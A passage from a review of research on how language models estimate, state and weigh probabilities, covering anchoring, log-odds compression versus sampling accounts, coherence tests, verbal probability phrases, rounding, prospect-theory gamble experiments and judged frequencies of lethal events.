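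Suppose a model would answer 100 without an anchor and gives the anchor a weight of 0.3. On a linear scale, its answer is 0.7 · 100 + 0.3 · A, where A is the anchor. On a logarithmic scale, it is 100^0.7 · A^0.3.

| Anchor | Answer, linear | Answer, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 73 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 370 | 200 |
| 67 | 90 | 89 |
| 150 | 115 | 113 |

An anchor of 10 halves the logarithmic model's answer, and an anchor of 1,000 doubles it. The same anchors raise the linear model's answer much more than they lower it. The ordinary anchoring index would be 0.30 for the linear model and 0.15 for the logarithmic one, although both give the anchor the same weight.

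Of these studies, only Jhang's measures the shift in ratios rather than differences, by replacing every estimate and anchor in the usual formula with its logarithm. But his anchors are as close to the true value as those in the last two rows, where linear and logarithmic scales give nearly the same answers. Huang and colleagues' relative difference for stray numbers ignores direction, so it isn't a substitute. Whether models anchor by ratio or by difference is therefore still unknown. A study could settle this by comparing a model's answer without an anchor to its answers with anchors ten times too high and ten times too low.

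Anchoring can also be mistaken for compression. If every prompt in a test contains the same example number A, and the model gives A a weight of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, its estimate of a true value T is A^0.3 · T^0.7. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.7, which looks like moderate compression even if the model would have been exactly right without the example. Changing the example distinguishes the two, because the anchored estimate is correct when T equals A, and that point moves with A. If the scale were compressed instead, changing the example would not change the estimates.

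## Probabilities stated by models

Even when they haven't been shown an anchor, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and underestimate that of near-certain ones. They might put a 1% risk at 4% or 9%, for example. Recent language models show little of this pattern on problems where researchers can calculate the right answer. But most experiments leave out events with probabilities below a few percent, and models often round to whole percentages, which can distort their estimates for those events.

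### Two ways to overstate a small probability

One account uses the log-odds of a probability p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1: 50% lies at 0, 10% at −2.2 and 1% at −4.6. Gonzalez and Wu (1999), who studied choices between gambles, and Zhang and Maloney (2012), who also studied estimates of frequency, described people's distortion as a straight line on this scale. If q is the probability that a person states,

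ln(q/(1 − q)) = γ · ln(p/(1 − p)) + (1 − γ) · ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)),

where γ is the slope and p₀ is the crossover, the one probability that comes out unchanged. With a crossover of 50%, the last term is zero and the formula is Stevens's power law applied to odds. A slope below 1 compresses them. For a true 1%, the odds are 1 to 99. With γ = 0.7 they become 1 to 99^0.7, or about 1 to 25, which is a probability of 3.9%.

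The other account is the Bayesian Sampler, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020. On this view, people judge an event by calling to mind N cases and counting the number x in which it happens. Because a few cases are weak evidence, they combine the count with a prior expectation:

estimate = (x + β) / (N + 2β),

where β is the strength of a prior centred on 50%, and β = 1 makes every probability equally likely beforehand. With ten samples and this uniform prior, the estimate is (x + 1)/12. If the true probability is 1%, all ten samples will lack the event about 90% of the time, and the person answers 1/12, or 8.3%. Most of the remaining time one sample contains it, and the answer is 16.7%. The average is 9.2%.

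In general, the average estimate is

N/(N + 2β) · p + β/(N + 2β).

This is the compromise that produces regression toward the middle, with 50% as the middle and, in this example, a weight of one sixth on the prior. The second term doesn't depend on p, so no estimate can fall below it, whereas the log-odds line has no such minimum.

| True probability | Log-odds line, slope 0.7 | Ten samples, uniform prior |
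|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 17.7% | 16.7% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 8.3% |

The two accounts differ by only one percentage point at 10% but by a factor of about 50 at 0.01%, so rare events are the best place to test them. However, the lowest probability that sampling can produce depends on the number of samples and the strength of the prior. With a uniform prior and 198 samples, it is only 0.5%, so a low answer rules out a small number of samples but not sampling itself.

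### Why a good estimator might distort probabilities

Neither formula explains why people would think in log-odds or draw so few samples. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, derive the distortion from more general assumptions. A person turns a probability into a noisy internal signal, then infers the probability from that signal as well as possible. When the noise is small, the average error has three parts:

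- Boundary regression pushes estimates inward because no probability can be below 0 or above 1.
- Likelihood repulsion pushes estimates away from the regions that the signal represents most precisely.
- Prior attraction pulls estimates toward probabilities that the person expects to be common.

The repulsion is the least intuitive part. Suppose a signal indicates 10%, but the true odds could be anywhere from half to twice as large. The true probability then lies between 5.3% and 18.2%, or from 4.7 points below 10% to 8.2 points above it, so without other information the best estimate is above 10%. A person overstates the probability because the signal is more precise near 0 than near 50%.

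Boundary regression alone can't explain the human pattern, because it is strongest at 0 and 1, where people's distortion fades. A high floor under every estimate has the same problem. Tong and colleagues conclude that precision must be U-shaped, highest near 0 and 1 and lowest in the middle. They recovered this shape, without assuming it, from 86 people's estimates of the percentage of dots in one colour and from data on gambles. When the percentages in a new experiment clustered around two values, people's expectations shifted to match, but the precision stayed U-shaped.

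On the log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 2% is about 18 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%. Researchers could test whether a language model represents probabilities similarly by comparing the distance between its hidden states for 1% and 2% with the distance between those for 50% and 51%.

### Identities that should equal zero

Most everyday events have no known true probability, but a set of judgements can still contradict itself. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used this to test GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models, all long since superseded. They took 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then added and subtracted the answers in ways that must give zero if the answers are coherent.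 Two of these identities are

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The first identity has two positive and two negative terms, so the floor that the Bayesian Sampler adds to each estimate cancels out. The second has one more positive term than negative, which leaves one floor uncancelled, equal to 0.083 with ten samples and a uniform prior. Identities with two more positive terms than negative ones should deviate from zero by twice as much.

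The judgements of all four models followed this pattern, as human judgements do. Larger models deviated less. When Zhu and Griffiths asked each question five times with random sampling, the answers varied most for events near 50% and least for those near 0% and 100%, as people's answers do.

These results don't decide between accounts of the distortion. An older theory, by Costello and Watts, holds that people sample without a prior but misread each sample with some probability d. The average estimate is then

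p · (1 − d) + (1 − p) · d = d + (1 − 2d) · p,

and with d = 1/12 this is exactly the line that ten samples and a uniform prior produce. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that the models' answers don't separate the two theories. They favour the Bayesian Sampler because other researchers have argued that predicting the next word amounts to implicit Bayesian inference, which is a reason from theory and not from these data.

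A log-odds distortion predicts much the same thing. Let A and B each have a probability of 30%, with a 10% chance of both and so a 50% chance of at least one:

| | First identity | Second identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ten samples, uniform prior | 0 | 0.08 |
| Log-odds line, slope 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Answering 50% to everything | 0 | 0.50 |

Sampling and constant noise on the log-odds scale both produce the pattern in the variance, so that pattern isn't decisive either. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale moves an estimate of 50% by about 12 percentage points, but an estimate of 1% by only about half a point.

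*Beyond Calibration* (2026) recounts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, while those for three or more exhaustive alternatives add up to more. Both accounts also predict this. For ten equally likely alternatives, the sampler's estimates add up to 167% and the log-odds line's to 177%. For a hundred, the totals would be 917% and 386%, so again only rare events distinguish the two accounts.

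### What newer models do

The conjunction fallacy is a violation of coherence in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A or B alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, many people thought that Linda, whose description fits a feminist, was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, gave GPT-5 the political questions from a large human study. According to Jhang's summary, GPT-5 committed the fallacy in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. People sometimes rate a conjunction above both of its parts, but GPT-5 never did, and the probabilities it gave an event and its opposite summed to almost exactly 1.

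That last result is weak evidence about compression, because the stated probabilities of an event and its opposite can sum to 100% however strong the distortion. They do so on average under sampling with a symmetric prior, and exactly when stated log-odds are a linear function of true log-odds with the crossover at 50%.

Other recent models make the error even less often. In *OptimismBench* (2026), the violation rate on English questions was 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. But a model may have learned the answer to the famous problem instead of the rule. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev, a model designed to make decisions, was right in all 500 trials of the original problem and wrong in all 500 trials of an edited version. The edited version still asked whether a person was more likely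 to have an occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group.

Jhang tested four configurations of recent commercial models on newly written problems. The gap between the probability of "A and B" and that of B was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher when he asked for the two probabilities in separate calls than in a single call. A model given both statements at once can keep its answers consistent, so single-call tests may make its underlying judgements look more coherent than they are.

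In another experiment, Jhang gave models a base rate of 1%, 10% or 30% and a test that catches 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. By Bayes's rule, a positive result multiplies the odds by 9, so the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. On the log-odds scale, these answers rise with the base rate at a slope of 1. Human-like compression would give a slope of 0.7, and a model that estimated the probability from ten samples and a uniform prior would answer 15.3% instead of 8.3%. The models' slopes were near 1, and their errors were small.

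This is good evidence that the models can state a correct probability without compressing it. It is weaker evidence about their judgement, because the prompt contained every number and the task was arithmetic. In a pilot with only four problems per condition, Jhang embedded similar problems in stories, and GPT-4o-mini's answers were off by an average of 11 percentage points and Qwen3-8B's by 30.

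### Coherence when the model must infer something first

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on problems where part of the information is hidden. In one kind of item, a source reports that a claim is true, and the model sees how often the source's past reports were right. Potash asked in separate calls how likely the claim is, how likely the source is to be careful, and how likely the claim is if the source is careful or careless. The law of total probability ties the answers together:

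P(true) = P(careful) · P(true if careful) + P(careless) · P(true if careless).

Potash measured the gap between the two sides in log-odds. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points, and 0.37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. He also asked some questions in three wordings to separate persistent contradictions from answers that vary with the phrasing. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's came mostly from the phrasing. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gap but leave most of Gemini's.

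The persistent gaps differed from item to item, with little shared direction. Shrinkage toward 50% would produce gaps of this kind even if it affected every item. For example, if a source has an 80% chance of being careful, and the claim is true 90% of the time when the source is careful and 30% when it is careless, the correct probability of the claim is 78%. The ten-sample estimator's direct answer is 73.3%, while its answers to the other questions combine to 70.8%. If the source has only a 20% chance of being careful, the direct answer is 43.3% and the combined one is 45.8%, so the gap changes sign. Sorting the items by whether the more likely kind of source makes the claim more or less likely would reveal this kind of distortion.

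Potash kept the probabilities in question between 10% and 90%, so his items can't show a floor. In one of Jhang's printed examples, GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that a keen hiker and birdwatcher both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it included one of 0.5%. With a uniform prior, the 2% answer would take at least 48 samples and the 0.5% answer at least 198. A single example can't establish how the model treats rare events, but the model clearly has no floor near 8%.

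### Everyday inferences

Many everyday probabilities can't be calculated, such as how likely it is that traffic was worse than usual if there was an accident on the highway. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, collected ratings from 0 to 100 for 210 inferences of this kind, with 25 to 30 people rating each one. They also asked eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate each inference 30 times.

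Models and people largely agreed about inferences that people found very likely or very unlikely. They disagreed in the middle of the scale, where people gave many ratings and models gave few. Shrinkage toward 50% predicts the opposite. On a sample of 30 inferences, raising the models' reasoning effort never changed the median rating significantly.

Since these inferences have no true probabilities, the models could be overconfident or the people too cautious. If people compress log-odds with a slope of 0.7, they will rate a true probability of 5% at about 11%, and a model that answers 5% will look extreme by comparison. But this compression can't explain why models avoid answers near 50%, because it barely changes people's ratings there.

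The models' ratings also varied far less than people's. Some difference is expected, because the comparison is between many people and repeated answers from one model, but pooling all the models' answers narrowed the gap without closing it. The small variation makes Zhu and Griffiths's variance test hard to repeat on newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Kamath and colleagues tested separately, gave almost the same rating every time.

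### What "unlikely" means to a model

Models often express a probability in words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 such expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51 and people at 37. People disagree about this word, with some placing it near 0 and others near 50.

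Most models also gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher numbers than people do, and they raised the numbers for "likely" and "probable" as well. Shrinkage toward 50% would overstate small probabilities, but it would lower the numbers for "likely" and "probable". The increase was about 2 points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable", a difference that was barely significant at best. So models seem to use these words with slightly different meanings than people do, and a reader who sees "side effects are unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model would state as a number. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) about another study of such words likewise warned that models often fail to match people's meanings.

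Petridis and colleagues also had models turn a number into a word and then, in a new conversation, turn the word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 27.7 for Llama3-8B. Answering 50 every time would give an error of 25. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only k different numbers will miss by at least 25/k on average. GPT-5.5 used 15, so its minimum average error is 1.7 points.

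*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) studied how models explain risks in plain language. It gave nine models 100 probabilities from a simulated forecasting system, covering floods, cancer and four other subjects. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely each event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the forecast was. A score from 0 to 1 reflected whether stronger phrases went with higher values and whether the model used the whole range of phrases.

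GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but 0.37 for uncertainty. The next best model for likelihood, Qwen3-32B, scored 0.78. Measured by the probabilities experts attach to likelihood phrases, GPT-5.4's choices were off by an average of 8 percentage points and most other models' by 24 to 41. The choices usually overstated the likelihood. Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help, so the difficulty was in choosing the phrase, not reading the numbers.

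The low scores for uncertainty are less serious than they look. For a forecast of 50%, the simulated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in the least certain case and 1.6 in the most certain. Both cases could reasonably be called "somewhat certain", and none of the cases should have been called "completely uncertain".

Phrases are especially imprecise for rare events. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "exceptionally unlikely" for any probability up to 1%, so risks of 1 in 300 and 1 in a million get the same label.

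### Rounding and favourite numbers

Percentages can be nearly as crude as phrases, because models round them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, had four OpenAI models divide the savings of 1,000 invented clients among 20 investments. Without web search, 89% to 100% of the allocations were multiples of 5, although the prompt didn't ask for round numbers. When the models had to search the web first, the share fell to 63–69% for the three GPT-5.4 models, but only to 96% for GPT-4o. Allocations must add up to 100%, which favours round numbers, so this is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

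Models also round their confidence in their own answers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence falls mostly between 80% and 100% and on multiples of 5. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) examined the five most probable tokens when a model states its confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, multiples of 5 accounted for 92.4% of the probability in LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B. On a scale from 0 to 20, they still accounted for 67.3% and 69.8%.

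Each whole number on the scale from 0 to 20 is a step of 5 percentage points, but only 5 of the 21 numbers are multiples of 5. Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points would not favor those 5 numbers over the rest. The models' tendency to answer with them therefore seems to come from the numerals themselves, although very confident answers would also cluster at 20.

People round too, often to signal that a figure is approximate. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that listeners take 65% as a rough value but 52% as a precise one. A model that rounds because it has learned this convention may be communicating its uncertainty appropriately, and rounding loses little information near 50%.

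Rounding to the nearest 5 percentage points turns a probability of 0.3% into 0%, along with everything else below 2.5%. A risk that should affect 3,000 people in a population of a million then appears to affect nobody. If the model avoids 0% because the event is possible, the nearest round numbers above it are 1% and 5%, which overstate the risk by factors of about 3 and 17. The average of many answers can still be right. A model that answered 5% in 6% of its runs and 0% in the rest would average exactly 0.3%, though no single answer would be a usable estimate.

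Rounding can also produce the pattern that the Bayesian Sampler predicts. If a model never states a probability below 1%, its estimates for rare events will be too high, even if it could have answered more precisely. To test rare events properly, researchers would have to ask for decimals or for odds such as 1 in 300. Using a scale shorter than 0 to 100 is not a remedy. In Jhang's experiments, shorter scales made models less likely to repeat a percentage from the prompt but increased their errors on problems with a correct answer.

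The numbers that models give most often depend on what the numbers are for. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked small open models for a random integer and calculated the exact probability of every possible answer. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's answers were less evenly spread than the base model's. When asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned version of Gemma-3-4B answered 17 almost every time, while its base version did not favour 17.

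When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, base models gave multiples of 10 about as often as expected by chance, and tuned models almost never did. Yet models with the same kind of training favour round numbers in estimates. This difference may reflect how people use numbers, since a number like 17 seems random to them and a round number like 20 seems approximate.

Ansari's experiment can't show whether instruction tuning also makes models round probabilities, because the models were asked only for random numbers. Researchers could use the same method to test this by asking base and tuned models for the probability of an event and comparing how much weight each gives to the answers 0%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%.

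## Small probabilities in choices between gambles

People often act as if a small probability were larger than they know it to be. For example, a person who buys a lottery ticket may know exactly how unlikely it is to win. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, treats this as part of how people decide, separate from any error in the probabilities they state.

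No language model has yet shown a stable version of the human pattern. On simple gambles, models that reason before they answer mostly choose the option with the higher expected payoff. Models that answer immediately are less consistent, and fitting a curve to their choices can make this inconsistency look like a human bias.

### Weights are not beliefs

In prospect theory, a chance p of winning an amount x is worth w(p) · v(x), where v(x) is the value of the amount and w(p) is the weight that the probability receives. The function w is the probability weighting function. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula for it is

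w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) takes its human baseline from Tversky and Kahneman, who estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

| Probability | Weight if γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.4% |
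| 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% |
| 50% | 42.1% |
| 90% | 71.2% |
| 99% | 91.2% |

For very small probabilities, the denominator is close to 1, so the weight is roughly p^γ. This is Stevens's power law again, with γ as the exponent.

Someone who gives a 1% chance a weight of 5.5% can still say correctly that it will come up once in a hundred tries. The weight describes only what the person would give up for that chance. A 1% chance of $1,000 is worth $10 on average. If every dollar counted equally, a person with γ = 0.61 would pay up to $55 for it. But people also value each extra dollar a little less than the one before, which Tversky and Kahneman described as v(x) = x^0.88, and this lowers the price to $37. A researcher who assumed that every dollar counts equally would estimate the weight from that price as 3.7%. So an estimate of the weighting function depends on what the researcher assumes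 about the value of money.

### Seven models and 35 pairs of gambles

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) estimated γ and the value function together, using 35 pairs of gambles. Economists had designed the pairs for this purpose and tested them on people in Vietnam. Each model chose 256 times per pair.

One series of pairs offers a 30% chance of 40 (otherwise 10) against a 10% chance of a larger prize (otherwise 5). The larger prize rises from 68 to 1,700 across the series. Someone who compares expected payoffs switches to the second option once the larger prize exceeds 145. Someone with γ = 0.61 and v(x) = x^0.55 switches at the same point, because the extra weight on the 10% chance offsets the lower value of extra money. The two differ in a second series with larger probabilities, where the person who compares expected payoffs switches to the riskier option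 at a prize of 54 and the other person switches at about 85.

The table shows each estimate and the weight it implies for a 10% chance. Wang and colleagues considered a fit reliable if its predictions were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and it did sufficiently better than guessing.

| | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.69 | 17% | not given |
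| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 19% | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 16% | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 14% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 | 13% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 | 12% | no |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.89 | 0.1% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 | 0.03% | yes |

Mistral's estimate looks human, while a 10% chance seems to have almost no effect on the choices of GPT-5 mini and Qwen2.5-7B. The last two estimates are doubtful even though the fits passed. For both models, the loss aversion parameter (how much more a loss counts than an equal gain) ended up at the limit of its allowed range, which usually means the formula doesn't describe the choices well.

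The instructions also required the open models to answer without reasoning, and allowed GPT-5 mini and Gemini to reason but not to calculate expected values. The estimates therefore describe quick choices, which the researchers wanted for comparison with people, rather than what the models would do without these instructions. The experiment included no probabilities below 10%, so the curves provide little evidence about rare events.

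### The same gambles in words

Wang and colleagues then tested the five open models with phrases such as "highly likely" in place of the percentages. To find the percentage that a model treated as equivalent to a phrase, they had it choose between, for example, a "likely" chance of $100 and a percentage chance of $100, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each option equally often.

With phrases in both gambles, Mistral's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33, so the model first seemed to overweight small probabilities and then to underweight them. Both fits counted as reliable. Llama's γ rose from 0.75 to 1.48 and Qwen2.5-14B's from 0.90 to 1.74. Qwen2.5-32B was the only model whose γ stayed below 1 in every version, which makes it the best candidate for a stable human-like curve. But its values closest to those of humans, 0.61 and 0.66, came from fits that failed the reliability test. Its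 reliable fits gave values between 0.78 and 0.87, which show only mild overweighting.

The phrases also changed the odds. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" stood in for 10%, although the model had treated that phrase like a 46% chance. For Mistral, the phrases for 10% and 30% were equivalent to 28% and 29%. The researchers rescaled the probabilities for each pair of phrases to add up to 100%, but Mistral's "10%" was still 22%. Some of the instability may therefore come from giving the models different gambles, rather than from the wording itself.

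### Stories and equations

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested another part of prospect theory, that people take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains. He compared choices presented as stories with choices presented as bare mathematics. In each story, the model chose between a guaranteed 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point and a 25% chance of 2 points, which all have the same expected value.

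The effect depended on the story. When the five models played the coach of a team that was behind in a championship game, they took the riskiest option 86% of the time, compared with 1% when the game was tied. In a story about changing careers, they took fewer risks when it was about losses. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation, they called the options equal in 396 of 400 answers. He concludes that the models learned these biases along with human language.

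The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. In a tied game, any certain lead wins the title, so playing safe is sensible and not a bias. In the mathematical version, o3's answers use a linear value function, which makes the options equal by definition, and Payne seems to have specified that function in the problem.

When the mathematical version required a choice, both models always took the certain option. A preference for certainty can also make prospect theory fit better than expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory best described the choices of eight of nine models, partly because it captured their preference for a sure option when expected values were equal. The same models showed only weak and inconsistent loss aversion. A good overall fit to prospect theory is therefore not evidence of a human-like probability weighting curve.

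### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three choices, each posed once as a gain and once as a loss:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

The models formed two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made choices that correlated at 0.86 to 1 with always taking the higher expected payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5, and their answers often changed when the researchers swapped the order of the options. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, and its choices correlated with people's at 0.42.

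Three pairs of gambles are too few to show that GPT-5.1 overweights small probabilities as much as people do, although the fitted γ was 0.81 for GPT-5.1 and 0.79 for people. A chooser with γ = 0.81 and v(x) = x^0.87 prefers the higher expected payoff in all three pairs, but so does one with γ = 1.16 and v(x) = x^1.33, who underweights small probabilities, and one with no distortion at all. The reported 95% interval for GPT-5.1's γ, 1.14 to 1.22, doesn't contain the estimate of 0.81. The gambles can rule out a stronger distortion, because a chooser with Tversky and Kahneman's human values would prefer the lower expected payoff in the second and third pairs.

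The estimate of γ also depends on the assumed choice noise. The main formula allows different amounts of noise for gains and losses. With a more standard formula, which has a single noise level and a parameter for loss aversion, the human γ falls from 0.79 to 0.13. At 0.13, a 50% chance would get a weight of 0.9%, less than the 1.9% for a 1% chance, which makes no sense as a description of people. Ge and colleagues advise against treating the parameters as precise estimates.

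Their comparison of related open models suggests that training in mathematical reasoning separates the two groups. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B differed from the conversational version mainly in choosing far more predictably. Its parameter for consistency in gains was 1,000, the highest value allowed, compared with 57 for the conversational version, while γ was only slightly higher, at 0.82 compared with 0.75.

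In Payne's stories, the reasoning models o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 (with reasoning) were about as sensitive to the framing as the other models. This doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues' result, because Payne's options all had the same expected value, and calculating it correctly would not favor any of them.

### Described and experienced odds

People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Ge and colleagues adapted this comparison by replacing the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They call the resulting difference the description–history gap.

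The gap between choices with described odds and choices with lists was small for most of the leading reasoning models and large for the conversational ones. With lists, the conversational models chose the higher expected payoff less often and became more like people, while people chose it more often. The fitted γ was between 0.99 and 1.00 for the three leading reasoning models. GPT-4.1's γ fell from 2.17 with described odds to 0.74 with lists. The γ of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model, fell from 1.16 to 0.71, so reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable estimate.

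A list of payoffs gives less information than stated odds, so a model that judges the list correctly may choose differently from one given the odds, even if both weight probabilities the same way. In 20 draws, a payoff with a 10% chance comes up exactly twice only 29% of the time and not at all 12% of the time. A model that must answer at once also has to average the payoffs without writing anything down. Both explanations fit Ge and colleagues' finding that many models chose better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

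### A chance of one in a thousand

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) included a question about a truly rare event, taken from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. Most people in the 1979 paper preferred a 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, but preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. Overweighting the small probability explains both choices.

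None of the four large models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) gave this pair of answers in any of 100 attempts. GPT-4's answers followed expected utility theory 92% of the time. Claude and Gemini always gave a combination that matched neither the human pattern nor expected utility theory.

These models had very likely seen the question in training, so they could have copied the human answers. Three of the four may have done that on another question from the same paper, where they gave the human answers every time. The models didn't give the human answers here, which is evidence against their having a human-like curve. But these models are now old, and one question with two parts can't establish what curve they have instead.

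*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked GPT-4o for the smallest amount it would accept instead of a gamble. On the 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, its prices were almost identical to the expected values. Because GPT-4o might have memorised published answers to those gambles, the paper estimated the model's parameters from a different set. For both gains and losses, γ was indistinguishable from 1, which means no distortion of probabilities. However, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which encourages calculating the expected value, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would do the same in a quick choice. An earlier study, using another method, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo gave small probabilities too little weight, the opposite of the human pattern.

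### Correcting choices with a prompt

Bini and colleagues also tested three prompts on 12 models from 2022 to 2024. The only one that helped was a sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. On three questions about prospect theory, it raised the share of rational answers by 4 percentage points.

Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility lowered that share by 10 points compared with the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the mistakes it describes, lowered it by 29 points and made human-like answers 20 points more common. The researchers attribute this to information overload. Alternatively, the models may have followed the summary's description of what people usually choose rather than the instruction to avoid it.

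In Ge and colleagues' experiment, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to choosing the higher expected payoff, but asking for a mathematical one often undid part of the improvement. The researchers suggest that a conversational model may respond to the mathematical request by writing more without calculating any better.

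## Estimating real-world quantities and risks

The gambles in those experiments had stated odds. Most real risks don't, so people have to estimate them from what they know, and they tend to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Small open language models make a similar error on general estimation questions, but their estimates are no more compressed than their incomplete information would justify.

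### Botulism, floods and heart disease

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) asked students how many people in the United States died each year from each of 41 causes. As a reference, one group received the true figure for motor vehicle accidents (50,000 deaths a year), and the other received the true figure for electrocution (1,000). The table shows each group's average estimates for six of the causes, using geometric means to limit the influence of extreme answers.

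| Cause | True deaths per year | Estimate, told 50,000 | Estimate, told 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Floods | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

The fitted curve passed from overestimates to underestimates at about 800 deaths a year in the first group and about 250 in the second. The larger reference number raised the estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which looks like anchoring.

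Causes with similar death tolls also got very different estimates. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, yet the students thought it killed about a quarter as many. Press coverage predicted some of these errors. Suicide was more common than homicide, but the local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide as from suicide.

### The slope, and what noise does to it

To measure compression, we can fit the same kind of line as for task durations, with E for the estimate and T for the true value:

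log E = a + b · log T.

A slope b below 1 again means compression. For the students, b was 0.42 with the large reference number and 0.53 with the small one. Both figures exclude the reference cause and smallpox, which killed nobody. With a slope of 0.42, a cause that killed 100 times as many people got an estimate only about 7 times as high.

The slope also depends on what people are judging. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many times more likely one cause of death was than another. For members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed group, judged ratios rose with true ratios at a slope of 0.70. When students compared how often two English words occur, the slope was 1.03, even though some true ratios exceeded 1,000. So people can judge large ratios without compressing them when they have plenty of experience with what they are comparing.

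Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested another explanation for the pattern, random error. They collected new estimates in Germany. When they predicted the estimates from the true frequencies, people seemed to overestimate rare risks and underestimate common ones, but the pattern reversed when they predicted the true frequencies from the estimates. They concluded that random error explains much but not all of the distortion.

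The reversal follows from how the slope is calculated. If r is the correlation between the two logarithms and s is the standard deviation of each, then

slope of estimate on truth = r · s(E) / s(T),

slope of truth on estimate = r · s(T) / s(E).

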